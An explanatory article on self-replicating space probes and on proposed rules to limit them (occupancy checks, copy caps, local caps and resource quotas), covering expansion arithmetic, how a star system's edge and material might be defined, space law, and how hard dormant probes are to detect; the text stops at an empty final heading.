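# Population caps, occupancy checks and resource quotas for self-replicating space probes

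## Self-replicating probes and the rules proposed to limit them

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft, or a set of machines that travel together, that flies to another star and builds copies of itself from local rock, metal and ice. The copies fly on to other stars and do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine able to build anything it has a description of could, in principle, also build itself. No such craft exists. The idea appeals to people who think about exploring the galaxy because the senders would pay for only the first few probes.

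Self-replicating probes can cause trouble because a lineage, meaning all the probes descended from one launch programme, including altered descendants, can keep multiplying without further spending or decisions by its makers. This has led to interest in rules that each probe would carry with it, such as copying itself only in a system that no other probe holds, stopping at a set number, or taking only a fixed share of the local material. Studies of probes sometimes mention such rules but seldom work them out, so most of the evidence on how they behave comes from research on animal contests, bacteria, computer networks, fisheries and planetary protection.

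### Barlow's scheme

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) sets out a plan for surveying every star in the galaxy, in enough numerical detail to test a rule against it. Part A of each probe consists of robots and small craft that explore a system and gather material. Part B is a slow assembler that refines the material and makes components for part C, a large factory that can then produce more of A and B. Only A and B travel. With their fuel, they have a mass of about ten million tonnes, a figure that comes from a design Robert Freitas published in 1980. The probe cruises at 1% of the speed of light and launches its daughter probes 1,000 years after it arrives.

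It is far from clear that anyone could build a self-replicating probe. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions whether a probe could make furnace linings, wire insulation and semiconductors from asteroid rubble without an industry to support it. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small manufacturing faults would accumulate from copy to copy. In his toy model, which assumes a 5 per cent loss of function per generation, expansion dies out 225 light years from home.

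If self-replicating probes work, Barlow would first send them to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years. Each of those sites would then launch 1,000 to 10,000 probes toward the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light years of Earth, and the sites those probes set up would launch more. He sets the longest hop at 100 light years, the greatest distance over which he assumes a probe has a better than 90 per cent chance of arriving.

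The speed of the whole enterprise follows from one cycle at the expansion front, the moving outer edge of the region that the lineage has reached. A newly arrived probe spends T_R years building. Its daughters then spend h/v_p years crossing a hop of h light years at speed v_p. The front has moved h light years in T_R + h/v_p years, so its speed is

v_e = h / (T_R + h/v_p)

With Barlow's numbers, the front advances 100 light years every 11,000 years, or at ten elevenths of the probe's own speed. Building slows the front only slightly because flying takes ten times as long. If probes went only to the next star, some 5 light years away, each cycle would take 1,000 years of building and 500 of flight, and the front would move at a third of the probe's speed.

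The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes 1,000 hops and 11 million years. Barlow rounds the time to 10^7 years and puts the number of factories at about 4 x 10^11, roughly one per star. The physicist Frank Tipler made a similar calculation three decades earlier. In *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan version of a paper he published in English in 1980, he assumes a speed of 0.05c, 100 years of building and 5 light years between stars. He gets 4 million years, or 300 million with the rockets of his day.

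### Why the growth is exponential only at first

If every site launches 1,000 probes and every probe founds a new site, one original site produces 1,000 probes in the first generation, a million in the second and 10^12 in the fourth. That is more than the number of stars in the galaxy, and on Barlow's timings it takes only 44,000 years. But after four hops of 100 light years, no probe can be more than 400 light years from the original site. A sphere of that radius holds about a million stars, so there would be about a million probes for each star.

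Probes can very soon multiply faster than they can reach new systems. From then on, their growth is limited by how fast the front reaches new systems. Barlow notes that the explored volume grows with the cube of time until the front has crossed the thickness of the galactic disc, about 1,000 light years, and only with the square of time after that. He expects each site to need to launch fewer probes as the explored sphere widens. Once the front has crossed the whole disc, no new systems remain.

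This also explains why published counts of generations differ so widely. *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1983) covers the galaxy in 11 generations with ten daughters per probe, because 10^11 is about the number of stars. Barlow's count is around 1,000. Eleven generations are enough to produce the probes, but spreading them over a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would then require hops of thousands of light years. With hops of 100 light years, it takes Barlow's 1,000 generations, which leaves many occasions on which a site could launch more probes than there are systems to receive them.

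### The dispute over built-in limits

As early as 1974, the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested that self-reproducing machines might carry messages between the stars. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of such machines, he wanted them to reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so that an expanding sphere of them would keep a constant density. Taken literally, this rule would not keep the density constant. If each machine makes one copy per fixed distance, then after twenty distances a founder has about a million descendants on the front, while the area of the front has grown only 400-fold since the first distance, so the density has risen more than a thousandfold. To hold it constant, a machine would have to respond to how many others were nearby, which it cannot work out from the distance it has travelled. Arbib also asked "What if they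 start to mutate?", a question that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote from the same passage.

Tipler instead used the probes to argue that no other species in the galaxy is capable of interstellar radio. He reasoned that any such species would also build probes, which would have reached the solar system long ago, and none are here. He set only a vague limit on copying, with each probe making "the necessary number of copies" and then exploring the system it is in. He also drew on ecology to suggest that a lineage would reproduce as fast as possible while colonising and later, in settled systems, send out only a few probes.

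Some critics doubted that a stopping point would hold. In a letter in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of replies to Tipler printed in *Physics Today* in March 1982, Gregory Benford objected that no template guarantees faithful copying and that Tipler's whole case rested on "the awesome power of unlimited doubling". He thought a careful society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light years). According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued the following year that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes, because a mutated line might attack the home world, or escape any reasonable limit on its reproduction and convert all the matter in the galaxy into copies.

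Wiley sides with Tipler, whose 1980 paper conceded the danger of runaway replication but answered that designers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions. Wiley suggests that a restriction could be built in so deeply that an altered copy would never start up, and that a simple checksum might be enough. Exploring the galaxy takes about one replication per star, or 10^11 in total, while a human body goes through some 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. So even if probes were no more reliable than human cells, he reckons, the chance of a runaway line arising anywhere in the galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

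The argument that limits are easy to keep assumes that building a ten-million-tonne industrial complex goes wrong no more often than a cell division does, and nobody has evidence for that. It also assumes that one of the limits is already working, because the total is one replication per star only if something stops probes from copying themselves in systems that another probe has reached. Without that limit, as the arithmetic above shows, a lineage could pass 10^12 replications before it had gone 500 light years.

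Barlow repeats Wiley's comparison but does not rely on it alone. He suggests that after the first million or so systems, each launching site could send out only about ten full probes and visit the other nearby stars with craft that lack part B and so cannot reproduce. He thinks this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. He also briefly mentions software limits on how many probes a factory may make and on the number of generations.

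### Four rules and what each requires

Barlow proposes that Earth stay in control of the probes. Probes that find complex life report to Earth and wait for orders. Every hundred years, the first ring of sites sends Earth a request for permission to continue. If no approval arrives for 1,000 years, an order to stop building goes down the chain of sites. Because the chain spans the galaxy, an order may take tens of thousands of years to reach the front. A probe there needs a rule it can apply using its own measurements or the messages it has already received.

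The occupancy rule lets a probe replicate only in a system that no other probe occupies. Gerard O'Neill imagined a similar rule in his 1981 book *2081*, where probes switch on a beacon when they arrive, look for other probes around the neighbouring stars, and send a copy only where they find none. To follow the rule, a probe needs an occupancy check, which is the set of observations and messages it uses to decide whether a system is occupied. Probes in Barlow's scheme would make this check routinely. His first ring of sites would send between 10,000 and a million probes to the same 15,000 stars, so at the upper end about sixty would arrive at each.

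Let N be the number of systems, S the number with a replicating site and V the number still vacant, so that S + V = N. If every probe obeys the rule perfectly, a new site can appear only in a vacant system, so each founding adds one to S and takes one from V. Founding stops when V reaches zero, so S can never exceed N, however many probes each site launches.

An occupancy check prevents a probe from settling in a system that already has a site. In an example with seven systems, one has a site at the start, and every site launches three probes. The first three probes settle in vacant systems, bringing the total to four sites. The three new sites launch nine probes, but only three systems are still vacant, so three probes settle and six reach occupied systems. The last three sites launch nine more probes, all of which reach occupied systems. The lineage ends with seven sites, whereas unrestrained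 tripling would have produced 40 over the same four generations.

It also ends with 22 probes, 15 of them idle. The occupancy rule limits the places where probes copy themselves, but it limits the number of probes only if each site also stops launching at some point.

A total copy limit sets a maximum number of probes for the whole lineage, wherever they are. It is the simplest of the four rules to state but requires the most information, since a probe about to replicate would have to know how many others exist at that moment. News of a launch on one side of the galaxy takes up to 100,000 years to reach the other, and in that time Barlow's front goes through nine more generations. A factory can easily count its own launches or the generations behind it, but neither count gives the total. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a generation counter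 modelled on the shortening ends of chromosomes.

A local cap sets a maximum number of probes within one star system. Distance is a smaller problem here, because signals cross a planetary system in hours or days. But the probe has to find every other machine in a very large and mostly dark volume, and it needs a rule for what to count. For example, one of Barlow's probes becomes a swarm of robots, an assembler and a factory, and the factory may have thousands of finished daughter probes waiting beside it for launch.

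A resource quota limits how much of a system's material probes may use, either as a fixed mass or as a share of the total. A probe alone in a system can keep to a fixed mass by recording how much it has mined. A share is harder to keep to, because the probe must estimate how much material the system contains and, if other probes have been at work, how much they have taken. Barlow's figures suggest that a quota need not be restrictive. A population of 10,000 probes at 10^10 kg each would total 10^14 kg, and he estimates that the probes and the factory together would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets.

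### False vacancy and false occupancy

The count for the occupancy rule assumed that every check gives the right answer. But a check can wrongly show an occupied system as empty (a false vacancy) or an empty system as occupied (a false occupancy).

A false vacancy puts a second factory in a system meant for one, where it draws on the same material as the first and may come into conflict with it. The larger problem is that the second factory launches probes too. Suppose every site launches b probes, and a probe that reaches an occupied system misreads it with probability p. Once all the systems are full, each surplus site produces b x p more surplus sites in the next generation. If b x p is below one, the surplus dies away. With ten launches per site and an error rate of 1 per cent, the lineage ends up with about a tenth more sites than there are systems, which seems tolerable. If b x p is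 above one, the surplus grows without end and the rule fails altogether. At the 10,000 launches that Barlow allows his early sites, a check that is right 999 times in 1,000 would produce ten new surplus sites for every old one.

That calculation treats the errors as independent, but they probably would not be. Copies carry the same instruments and software, so if one probe overlooks an occupant, the next is likely to overlook it too.

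A false occupancy, in which a probe mistakes a vacant system for an occupied one, wastes a flight (10,000 years for a 100-light-year hop) and leaves a usable system idle, but it creates no extra probes. A later probe may correct the mistake, unless the first one's report has persuaded the others not to come. The lineage is in danger only if the error is so common that the average site founds less than one successor. If each site launches ten probes, all to vacant systems, more than nine in ten would have to make this error. Launching more probes from each site lets a lineage tolerate a higher rate of false occupancy but, by the same multiplication, a lower rate of false vacancy, in which a probe mistakes an occupied system for a vacant one.

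## What counts as one star system, and as its material

A probe can also misread a system if it draws the system's edge in a different place than the first probe to arrive did. Alpha Centauri consists of a pair of Sun-like stars and a faint third star, Proxima, about 0.2 light years from the pair. If a factory is already running beside Proxima, a probe that arrives at one of the bright stars could search the space around that star perfectly and still find nothing. Whether it may build there depends on whether its software treats Alpha Centauri as one system or three. The probe's makers have to settle such cases before launch, with a definition based on quantities the probe can measure.

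### Four ways to draw the edge

The easiest edge to picture is the orbit of the outermost planet, which for the Sun is Neptune's, at 30 astronomical units (au, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). This edge leaves out a lot of material. *The Birth Environment of the Solar System* (2010) describes the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies that thins out sharply near 50 au, and beyond it the Oort cloud, a huge, roughly spherical swarm of comets. The edge also moves whenever someone finds another planet. Some astronomers suspect a ninth planet orbits the Sun at 400 to 800 au, and finding it would push the edge out more than tenfold.

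A fixed radius avoids that problem. *Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood* (Fernandez-Puig, Morales and colleagues, 2026) puts the outer limit of the Oort cloud at 0.8 to 1.6 light years, so a radius of 1.6 light years would take in nearly all the Sun's comets. But how far out a star can hold comets depends on its mass, so one radius does not suit every star. Nearly 80 per cent of the stars in the galaxy are red dwarfs, which are lighter than the Sun, and one with a tenth of the Sun's mass can hold comets less than half as far out as the Sun can.

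A boundary based on gravity adjusts to the star. A star keeps only what it can hold against the tidal pull of the galaxy, and the usual measure of that reach is the Hill radius:

R_H = a x (m / 3M)^(1/3)

Here a is the star's distance from the centre of the galaxy, m is the star's mass and M is the galaxy's mass. Souami, Cresson and colleagues (2020), in *On the local and global properties of the gravitational spheres of influence*, take a as 25,000 light years and M as 2.32 x 10^11 times the Sun's mass. For the Sun, 3M/m is then about 7 x 10^11, and its cube root is about 8,860. Dividing 25,000 light years by 8,860 gives 2.82 light years.

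That calculation treats the galaxy as a single mass at its centre. *Tidal Tails of Galactic Open Clusters* (2026), a review of how star clusters lose their stars, gives a version that uses the galaxy's measured rotation instead:

r_J = [G x m / 4A(A - B)]^(1/3)

G is the gravitational constant, and A and B are the Oort constants, which describe how stars near the Sun move around the galaxy. With A at about 15 and B at about -12 kilometres per second per thousand parsecs, the formula gives roughly 4.5 light years for the Sun. *The stability in the most external region of the Oort Cloud* (2019) uses a similar figure, 280,000 au or 4.4 light years. The Sun's edge is therefore either well short of Alpha Centauri or just beyond it, depending on the model of the galaxy.

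Other definitions of gravitational control give much smaller radii. Souami and colleagues calculate that the Sun's pull exceeds the galaxy's only within 0.05 light years. By their calculation, treating the Sun as the central body and the galaxy as a disturbance makes sense only within 0.71 light years. "Where the star's gravity dominates" is therefore too vague an instruction for a probe, because the possible radii differ more than fiftyfold.

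Position alone does not settle the matter either. The true boundary is shaped more like a lemon than a sphere, according to *Star Clusters in Evolving Galaxies* (2018), and an object inside it may merely be passing through. To find out, a probe would have to compare the object's energy of motion with the energy that binds it to the star. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues use this ratio for pairs of stars:

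R = r x v^2 / 2G(m1 + m2)

Here r is the separation, v is the relative speed, and m1 and m2 are the two masses. If R is 1 or less, gravity holds the two together. The same test works for a comet. At 100,000 au from the Sun, a comet escapes if it moves faster than about 130 metres per second. To apply the test, a probe would need to measure the speeds of a great many comets, each a dark lump of ice a few kilometres across and more than a light year away.

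The remaining option is to assign every object to the nearest star. The Sun's system would then extend halfway to Alpha Centauri, about 2.1 light years. A probe needs only a good star map to apply this rule, but the rule doesn't account for mass. Proxima would get everything up to the midpoint between it and Alpha Centauri A and B, even though that pair is about sixteen times as massive.

### Companions, wanderers and passing stars

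Alpha Centauri poses another problem for the nearest-star rule. Its two bright stars circle each other every 80 years, so under the rule a comet in a wide orbit around both would keep switching from one star's system to the other's. The energy test counts the pair as one system and, with good enough measurements, also shows that Proxima belongs to it.

Those measurements are often missing, even for nearby stars. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues applied the test to 351 slow-moving close pairs of stars near the Sun. They classed 54 pairs as bound and 239 as unbound stars that merely travel together. They could not classify the other 58 because they lacked the mass of at least one star, and they treated those pairs as unbound. If a probe did the same and was wrong, it would allow two factories in one system. The catalogue the team used also omits the two bright stars of Alpha Centauri, which are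 too bright for the Gaia space telescope to measure properly. A probe with only that catalogue would list Proxima as a single star.

Gravitational boundaries also overlap. If the Sun's boundary lies 4.4 light years out, it encloses Alpha Centauri. Alpha Centauri is heavier, so its boundary also encloses the Sun. The smaller Hill radii overlap as well, and the comet clouds may too. The Dutch astronomer Jan Oort originally placed the Sun's comets between 25,000 and 200,000 au, as *Oort cloud Ecology II* (2021) recounts, and a cloud 200,000 au (3.2 light years) in radius would overlap a similar one around Alpha Centauri. Two probes could then both claim the same comet between the stars without either making an error.

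Some objects belong to no star. The comet 3I/ATLAS, which astronomers discovered in 2025, came from interstellar space at about 58 kilometres per second and will return there. It spends about five years inside Neptune's orbit and some 17,000 years within 1.6 light years of the Sun, but it is never gravitationally bound to the Sun. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues suggest that such visitors may be comets that passing stars pulled out of other stars' clouds. *A halo of trapped interstellar matter surrounding the solar system* (2022) calculates that a star also holds a changing population of captured interstellar material.

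Planets that orbit no star matter more because they contain far more material. Under the gravity rule they belong to no system, so an occupancy rule that covers only star systems would not apply to a probe that reaches one. One solution is to treat each starless planet as its own system. By the Hill formula, the gravity of a planet with Jupiter's mass would dominate within about 0.28 light years.

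Stars also pass close to one another. Gliese 710, an orange star now 62 light years away, will pass about 12,800 au from the Sun in 1.34 million years, according to Fernandez-Puig and colleagues. It will spend about 70,000 years inside the Oort cloud. Under the fixed-radius rule, the two stars would count as one system for that time, although they are not bound to each other, since their energy ratio at the closest point is about 870, far above the limit of 1. Under the nearest-star rule, the Sun's edge would shrink to 6,400 au on that side. The pass will also change what the Sun holds. *Galactic Tide and Local Stellar Perturbations on the Oort Cloud* (2019) finds that it will widen the orbits of comets between about 10,000 and 100,000 au.

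A pass as close as that happens to a given star only about once in 48 million years, but more distant passes are common. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues estimate that each star has 10.6 passes within 3.3 light years every million years, give or take 4.5. At that rate, a star would have more than a hundred such passes in the 11 million years that Barlow's probes need to cross the galaxy. A star map carried from home would be badly out of date by then, and forecasts are not fully reliable either. *Stars that approach within one parsec of the Sun* (2022) reports that newer data cut the estimated distance of another encounter, with the star HD 7977, from 1.4 light years to 0.2.

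| Edge | Distance from the Sun | Matter that two systems could both claim | Matter that no system claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost planet | 30 au | Almost none | Outer comets and everything between the stars |
| Fixed radius of 1.6 light years | 100,000 au | Everything in the overlap when stars are less than 3.2 light years apart | Objects beyond the radius |
| Gravitational hold | 178,000 to 280,000 au | Comets between neighbouring stars | Starless planets and interstellar objects |
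| Nearest star | 134,000 au toward Alpha Centauri | None, if both probes use the same map and date | None |

Combining two of these would probably work better. A probe could first group stars using the energy test, then assign every other object to the nearest group. Alpha Centauri would count as one system, and every starless planet would belong to a system. Part of the Sun's comet cloud would still belong to Gliese 710 for about 140,000 years, so the rule would also have to cover bodies that change systems while a probe is mining them.

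### What the system contains

A resource quota limits probes to a share of a system's material, so the total material must also be defined. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella, 2026) compiles published masses for everything that orbits the Sun. The table below draws on that compilation but corrects its total for the rocky planets from 2.07 Earth masses to 1.98, which is the sum of the individual figures.

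| Component | Mass in Earth masses | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | Very small |
| Giant planets | 444.6 | Below 0.01% |
| Rocky planets | 1.98 | Below 0.01% |
| Moons | 0.108 | Small |
| Main asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 20% |
| Classical Kuiper belt | 0.020 | 30% |
| Scattered disc (icy bodies on stretched orbits) | 0.05 | 0.017 to 0.147 |
| Oort cloud | About 10 | 1 to 100 |

The Oort cloud's mass is very uncertain because nobody has observed the cloud directly. Astronomers count the comets that fall in toward the Sun, estimate what fraction of the cloud they represent, and convert each comet's brightness into a mass. A small change at any step changes the total. *Dynamical Population of Comet Reservoirs* (2022) reports 1 to 5 Earth masses using one brightness conversion and 0.5 to 2 using another. *The Orbit and Size-Frequency Distribution of Long Period Comets Observed by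 Pan-STARRS1* (2019) gives 0.28 Earth masses by one method and about three times that by another, both as lower limits. *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* estimates 2 to 40 Earth masses for the outer cloud alone.

The mass of the asteroid belt is much easier to measure. In *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018) calculated it from the belt's gravitational pull on planets and spacecraft. They claim an error of less than 1 per cent, far smaller than the error Menichella allows. A probe could use the same method in a new system, without finding every asteroid, if it tracked the planets and its own craft for long enough.

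### One per cent of what?

Given the masses in the table, a one per cent quota could mean any of the following amounts. "Solid material" here excludes the rock and ice deep inside the giant planets, which probes could hardly reach.

| What counts as the system's material | One per cent, in kg | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the Sun | 2 x 10^28 | Seven times the mass of all the planets |
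| Everything except the Sun | 2.7 x 10^25 | Twice the rocky planets, moons and belts together |
| Solid material, with the Oort cloud | 7 x 10^23 | Slightly more than Mars |
| Solid material, without the Oort cloud | 1.3 x 10^23 | Nearly two of Earth's Moon |
| Small bodies, without the Oort cloud | 4.2 x 10^21 | Nearly twice the asteroid belt |
| Asteroid belt only | 2.4 x 10^19 | A tenth of the asteroid Vesta |

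The largest of these amounts is more than 800 million times the smallest. If the Sun counts, probes could use up every planet and still be within the quota. Even if only the small bodies count, one per cent of their mass is nearly twice that of the asteroid belt. Probes could therefore consume the entire belt without exceeding the quota, because distant comets make up most of the total. To protect the belt, a quota would have to apply to it separately.

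Where the system's edge is set also affects the quota. A probe that counts the Oort cloud as part of the system is allowed more than five times as much solid material, and almost all of the increase comes from comets that the probe may never visit and whose mass it cannot measure.

A quota might instead apply to the scarcest element that a probe needs. Suppose that an element makes up one part in a million of the asteroid belt but 1 per cent of a finished probe. A quota of 1 per cent of the belt's supply of that element would be 2.4 x 10^13 kg. Each of Barlow's ten-million-tonne probes would contain 10^8 kg of it, so the quota would allow about 240,000 probes. A quota of 1 per cent of the belt's total mass would allow 2.4 billion. These concentrations are illustrative, but the two limits always differ by a factor equal to the element's concentration in the probe divided by its concentration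 in the belt.

Counting an element also prevents probes from taking nearly all of it while mining less than one per cent of the belt's mass, which they could do if most of the supply sits in a few rich asteroids. But the scarcest element depends on the probe's design, so two lineages that need different elements could each keep to one per cent and still disagree about how much the other had used.

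### The same gap in space law

Lawyers have had a similar problem since 1967, because the Outer Space Treaty does not define "celestial body". Article II, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, prohibits states from appropriating outer space, "including the Moon and other celestial bodies", by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. De Man's *The Commercial Exploitation of Outer Space and Celestial Bodies* (2010) explains that the drafters left their terms undefined because they feared scientific and technical advances would make any definition obsolete.

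The gap matters most for small objects. The Space Review describes a broad reading in which any natural body beyond Earth's atmosphere counts as a celestial body, down to meteoroids. Pop (2001), in *A Celestial Body is a Celestial Body is a Celestial Body*, thinks that some asteroids and comets fall outside the term, which would allow people to own them. He compares three tests. The first sets a minimum size, but nobody has found a natural place to draw the line between a speck of dust and a moon. The second depends on use, so the same asteroid is a celestial body when it supports a base and ore when someone mines it. The third, from a 1960s working group, counts only natural objects that people cannot move from their orbits.

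The movability test would work badly for self-replicating probes. De Man objects that future technology could move such large objects that nothing would still count as a celestial body, and a growing population of factories might be able to do this. Under the test, a lineage could lawfully own more each time its power increased. De Man also argues that Article II needs no definition of a celestial body, because it covers all of outer space and so leaves no category of small objects open to appropriation. That seems the better reading of the text, but the lack of a definition still worries some lawyers, and Epstein (2024) warns in *Protecting the Cosmos* that it could bring legal and political conflict into space.

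Even on De Man's reading, the treaty would not stop a probe from building. Article VIII preserves ownership of launched objects, including those "constructed on a celestial body", so a state could arguably own a factory made of local rock without having any claim to the ground beneath it. The treaty also gives all states free access to every area of celestial bodies. A probe that did not copy itself in an occupied system would respect that access, but a state that used its probe's presence to keep others out would probably be appropriating the system by occupation.

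It is uncertain whether any of this applies at Alpha Centauri. The Outer Space Treaty sets no outer limit, but Pop considers it unreasonable to extend terrestrial law across the universe. He would stop at the edge of the solar system, as the later Moon Agreement does. He places that edge where the Sun's gravitational hold ends, perhaps halfway to the nearest star, but the Hill and nearest-star calculations give different distances for those two points.

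De Man proposes letting the meaning of "celestial body" vary with the activity each provision regulates. A duty to open bases to visitors concerns only bodies large and solid enough to support a base, while a ban on placing weapons should cover much smaller ones. The rules for probes could do the same. An occupancy rule is meant to keep two factories from settling in one place, so it could count each group of stars bound by gravity as one system. A quota could apply to a single belt or moon that the probe can weigh, so it would not depend on where the comet cloud ends.

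## Finding out whether a system is already occupied

A probe has to search everything inside the boundary its makers have set for the system. A working factory should be fairly easy to find because it gives off a lot of heat. A small probe that has switched itself off is much harder to find. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, expect exploratory probes to be about 1 to 10 metres across, so finding a dormant 10-metre probe in an asteroid belt is a fair test of an occupancy check.

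### How faint a dormant probe is

A dormant probe gives itself away only by the starlight it reflects and the heat it radiates. The reflected light that reaches a telescope is proportional to

A x d^2 / (r^2 x s^2)

Here A is the fraction of light the probe reflects, d is its diameter, r is its distance from the star and s is its distance from the telescope. Halving the diameter cuts the light reaching the telescope to a quarter. Light spreads out between the star and the probe, and again between the probe and the telescope. If the telescope is close to the star, r and s are nearly equal, and doubling both cuts the light to a sixteenth.

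Suppose the probe reflects 10 per cent of the light, like a dark asteroid, and orbits 2.7 au from the Sun, in the middle of the main belt. The standard formula for asteroid brightness gives it a magnitude of about 31.4 when it is closest to Earth. (Larger magnitudes are fainter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.) Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, used images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California that reaches about magnitude 20.5. The probe would be more than 20,000 times too faint for it. The smallest object that telescope could detect in the middle of the belt would be about 1.5 kilometres across. Even one of Barlow's fully fuelled probes would be too small, since ten million tonnes at the density of water would make a ball only 270 metres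 across.

A dormant probe would be hard to distinguish from a boulder by its heat. The 10-metre probe would absorb about 13 kilowatts of sunlight and radiate it again as infrared, but so would a boulder of the same size and colour. Circuits running on 100 watts would add less than 1 per cent. A working factory would give off far more heat. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) assumes that each factory module needs 2 megawatts of electricity, from reactors that turn about 30 per cent of their heat into power. Each module would therefore give off nearly 7 megawatts of heat, around 500 times as much as the dormant probe. Because the factory generates this heat itself, the amount reaching a telescope falls with the square of the distance between them and does not depend on how far the factory is from the star.

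A newly arrived probe could send small craft into the belt to search it up close. With a telescope as good as the Californian one, a craft would have to come within about 1.7 million kilometres of the dormant probe to detect it. If the belt is a ring from 2.1 to 3.3 au and 1 au thick, its volume equals that of about 3.5 million spheres of that radius. A hundred craft drifting through the belt at 5 kilometres per second and watching in every direction would need about 330 years for an even chance of detecting the probe. This figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the craft always see the probe's sunlit side and that the probe is not sitting on an asteroid. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) cites an estimate that finding machines on the surface would require images of some 10,000 asteroids with 10-centimetre pixels.

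### How much of the Solar System anyone has searched

In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas, whose probe design Barlow later used, called for a systematic search for alien artefacts in the Solar System. According to Ellery, the favoured places were orbits around the Earth and the Moon and the libration points, where a craft can keep pace with both bodies. Ellery reports that Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched around two of the libration points with telescopes, down to magnitude 14, and found nothing. At the Moon's distance, a fully lit 10-metre object would be about magnitude 14 if it reflected 30 per cent of the light and about magnitude 15 if it reflected 10 per cent. The search therefore came close to the sensitivity needed to detect a 10-metre probe, but it covered only a very small region.

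Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu calculated how much confidence such searches justify. They start with even odds that a place contains an artefact. If searchers find nothing after covering a fraction f of the place in enough detail to reveal an artefact, the probability that it is empty rises to 1 / (2 - f). If the search was too coarse, the probability stays at one half, however much ground it covered. The table applies their formula to their rough estimates of f.

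| Place | Fraction searched finely enough | Probability that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 |
| Moon | At most 0.5 | At most 0.67 |
| Mars | At most 0.1 | At most 0.53 |
| Asteroid belt | At most 0.001 | 0.50 |

Spacecraft have photographed much more of the Moon since then, at a resolution of about half a metre. Ellery thinks this is enough to rule out artefacts on its surface. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that nobody has searched the images systematically, although computer programs have picked out an Apollo landing site. Their caution seems right, because a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder look much the same in such a picture, as Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note. Maps of other bodies are much coarser. Vidal and colleagues list resolutions of 100 metres for Mars as a whole, 250 metres for Mercury and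 about 10 kilometres for the moons of Uranus. Better instruments would help, but *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) concludes that existing ones could already carry out many searches of the Solar System that nobody has done.

Villarroel and colleagues searched for flashes of light in the Earth's shadow. Satellites and debris cannot glint there, so a light in the shadow must come from something that shines by itself or lies beyond the shadow's reach. Of the 11,029 brief flashes they started with, 262 were in the shadow. After they removed known asteroids and faulty images, one case of interest remained. It may have been a single moving object, such as an uncatalogued asteroid or a spacecraft, or a group of separate flashes of unknown origin. They worked out where a single object should have been 71 minutes later, but that spot fell in a gap between the camera's detectors.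 In a second, automated search of 224,168 images, they found no trains of flashes in the shadow, although they readily found trains from satellites elsewhere in the sky with the same program. The method would miss a dormant probe near the Earth, because the probe would not make its own light.

Searches can also produce false alarms. Vidal and colleagues describe a photographic plate from April 1950 with nine points of light that are missing from a plate taken half an hour earlier. Villarroel's group has suggested that such lights were sunlight glinting off objects in orbit, seven years before the first artificial satellite. Other astronomers have blamed flaws in the photographic emulsion, and in 2026 Watters and colleagues disputed much of the evidence for objects in orbit. If a probe treated every unexplained light as an occupant, a flaw in its camera could cause it to abandon a vacant system.

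### Whether mining would leave a trace

A probe might find traces of mining more easily than it could find the miner. In 2022, Ellery suggested that factories would leave unusual amounts of certain clays on asteroids. By 2025, he had worked through the chemistry and was much more doubtful about this.

A factory could treat asteroid minerals with hydrochloric acid to free useful materials, which would leave clays such as kaolinite and montmorillonite. But water also makes clays on asteroids naturally, and the spectra of clays heated above about 700°C in laboratories resemble those of several kinds of carbon-rich meteorite. The factory could separate iron, nickel and cobalt by using carbon monoxide to turn each into a gas under different conditions, then turn the gases back into pure metal for immediate use. Making drilling mud might leave a surplus of calcium chloride, but the factory could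 recover its acid from that. Digging would leave scars, but many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble.

Discarded machinery would be much clearer evidence. Ellery expects to find little of it, because a factory that has to build all its own parts does best if it wastes nothing and reuses old equipment. The first factories might well be more wasteful than this, but an occupancy check also has to detect the ones that leave little behind.

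Ellery proposes looking for traces of nuclear power on the Moon instead. He expects probes to put their main factories on a large moon, where gravity makes materials easier to handle, and to run them on thorium. In a reactor, thorium-232 absorbs neutrons and becomes uranium-233, which then splits. The products include neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an old reactor site could have an abnormal ratio of thorium to either of them. A similar anomaly led scientists to discover a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon, which ran about 1.8 billion years ago. The uranium there contained too little uranium-235.

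He calculates that 1.5 million factory modules would use almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and he thinks they would leave a widespread signature. But he also estimates that the Moon's crust contains about 10^13 tonnes of thorium. A thousand years of production would use less than a millionth of that, so a probe would probably have to take samples near the old reactors or their waste. A factory that ran on sunlight would leave no such trace. Because these isotopes last for billions of years, the ratio could show that someone once ran a reactor there, but not whether anyone is still there.

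### What a clear survey is worth

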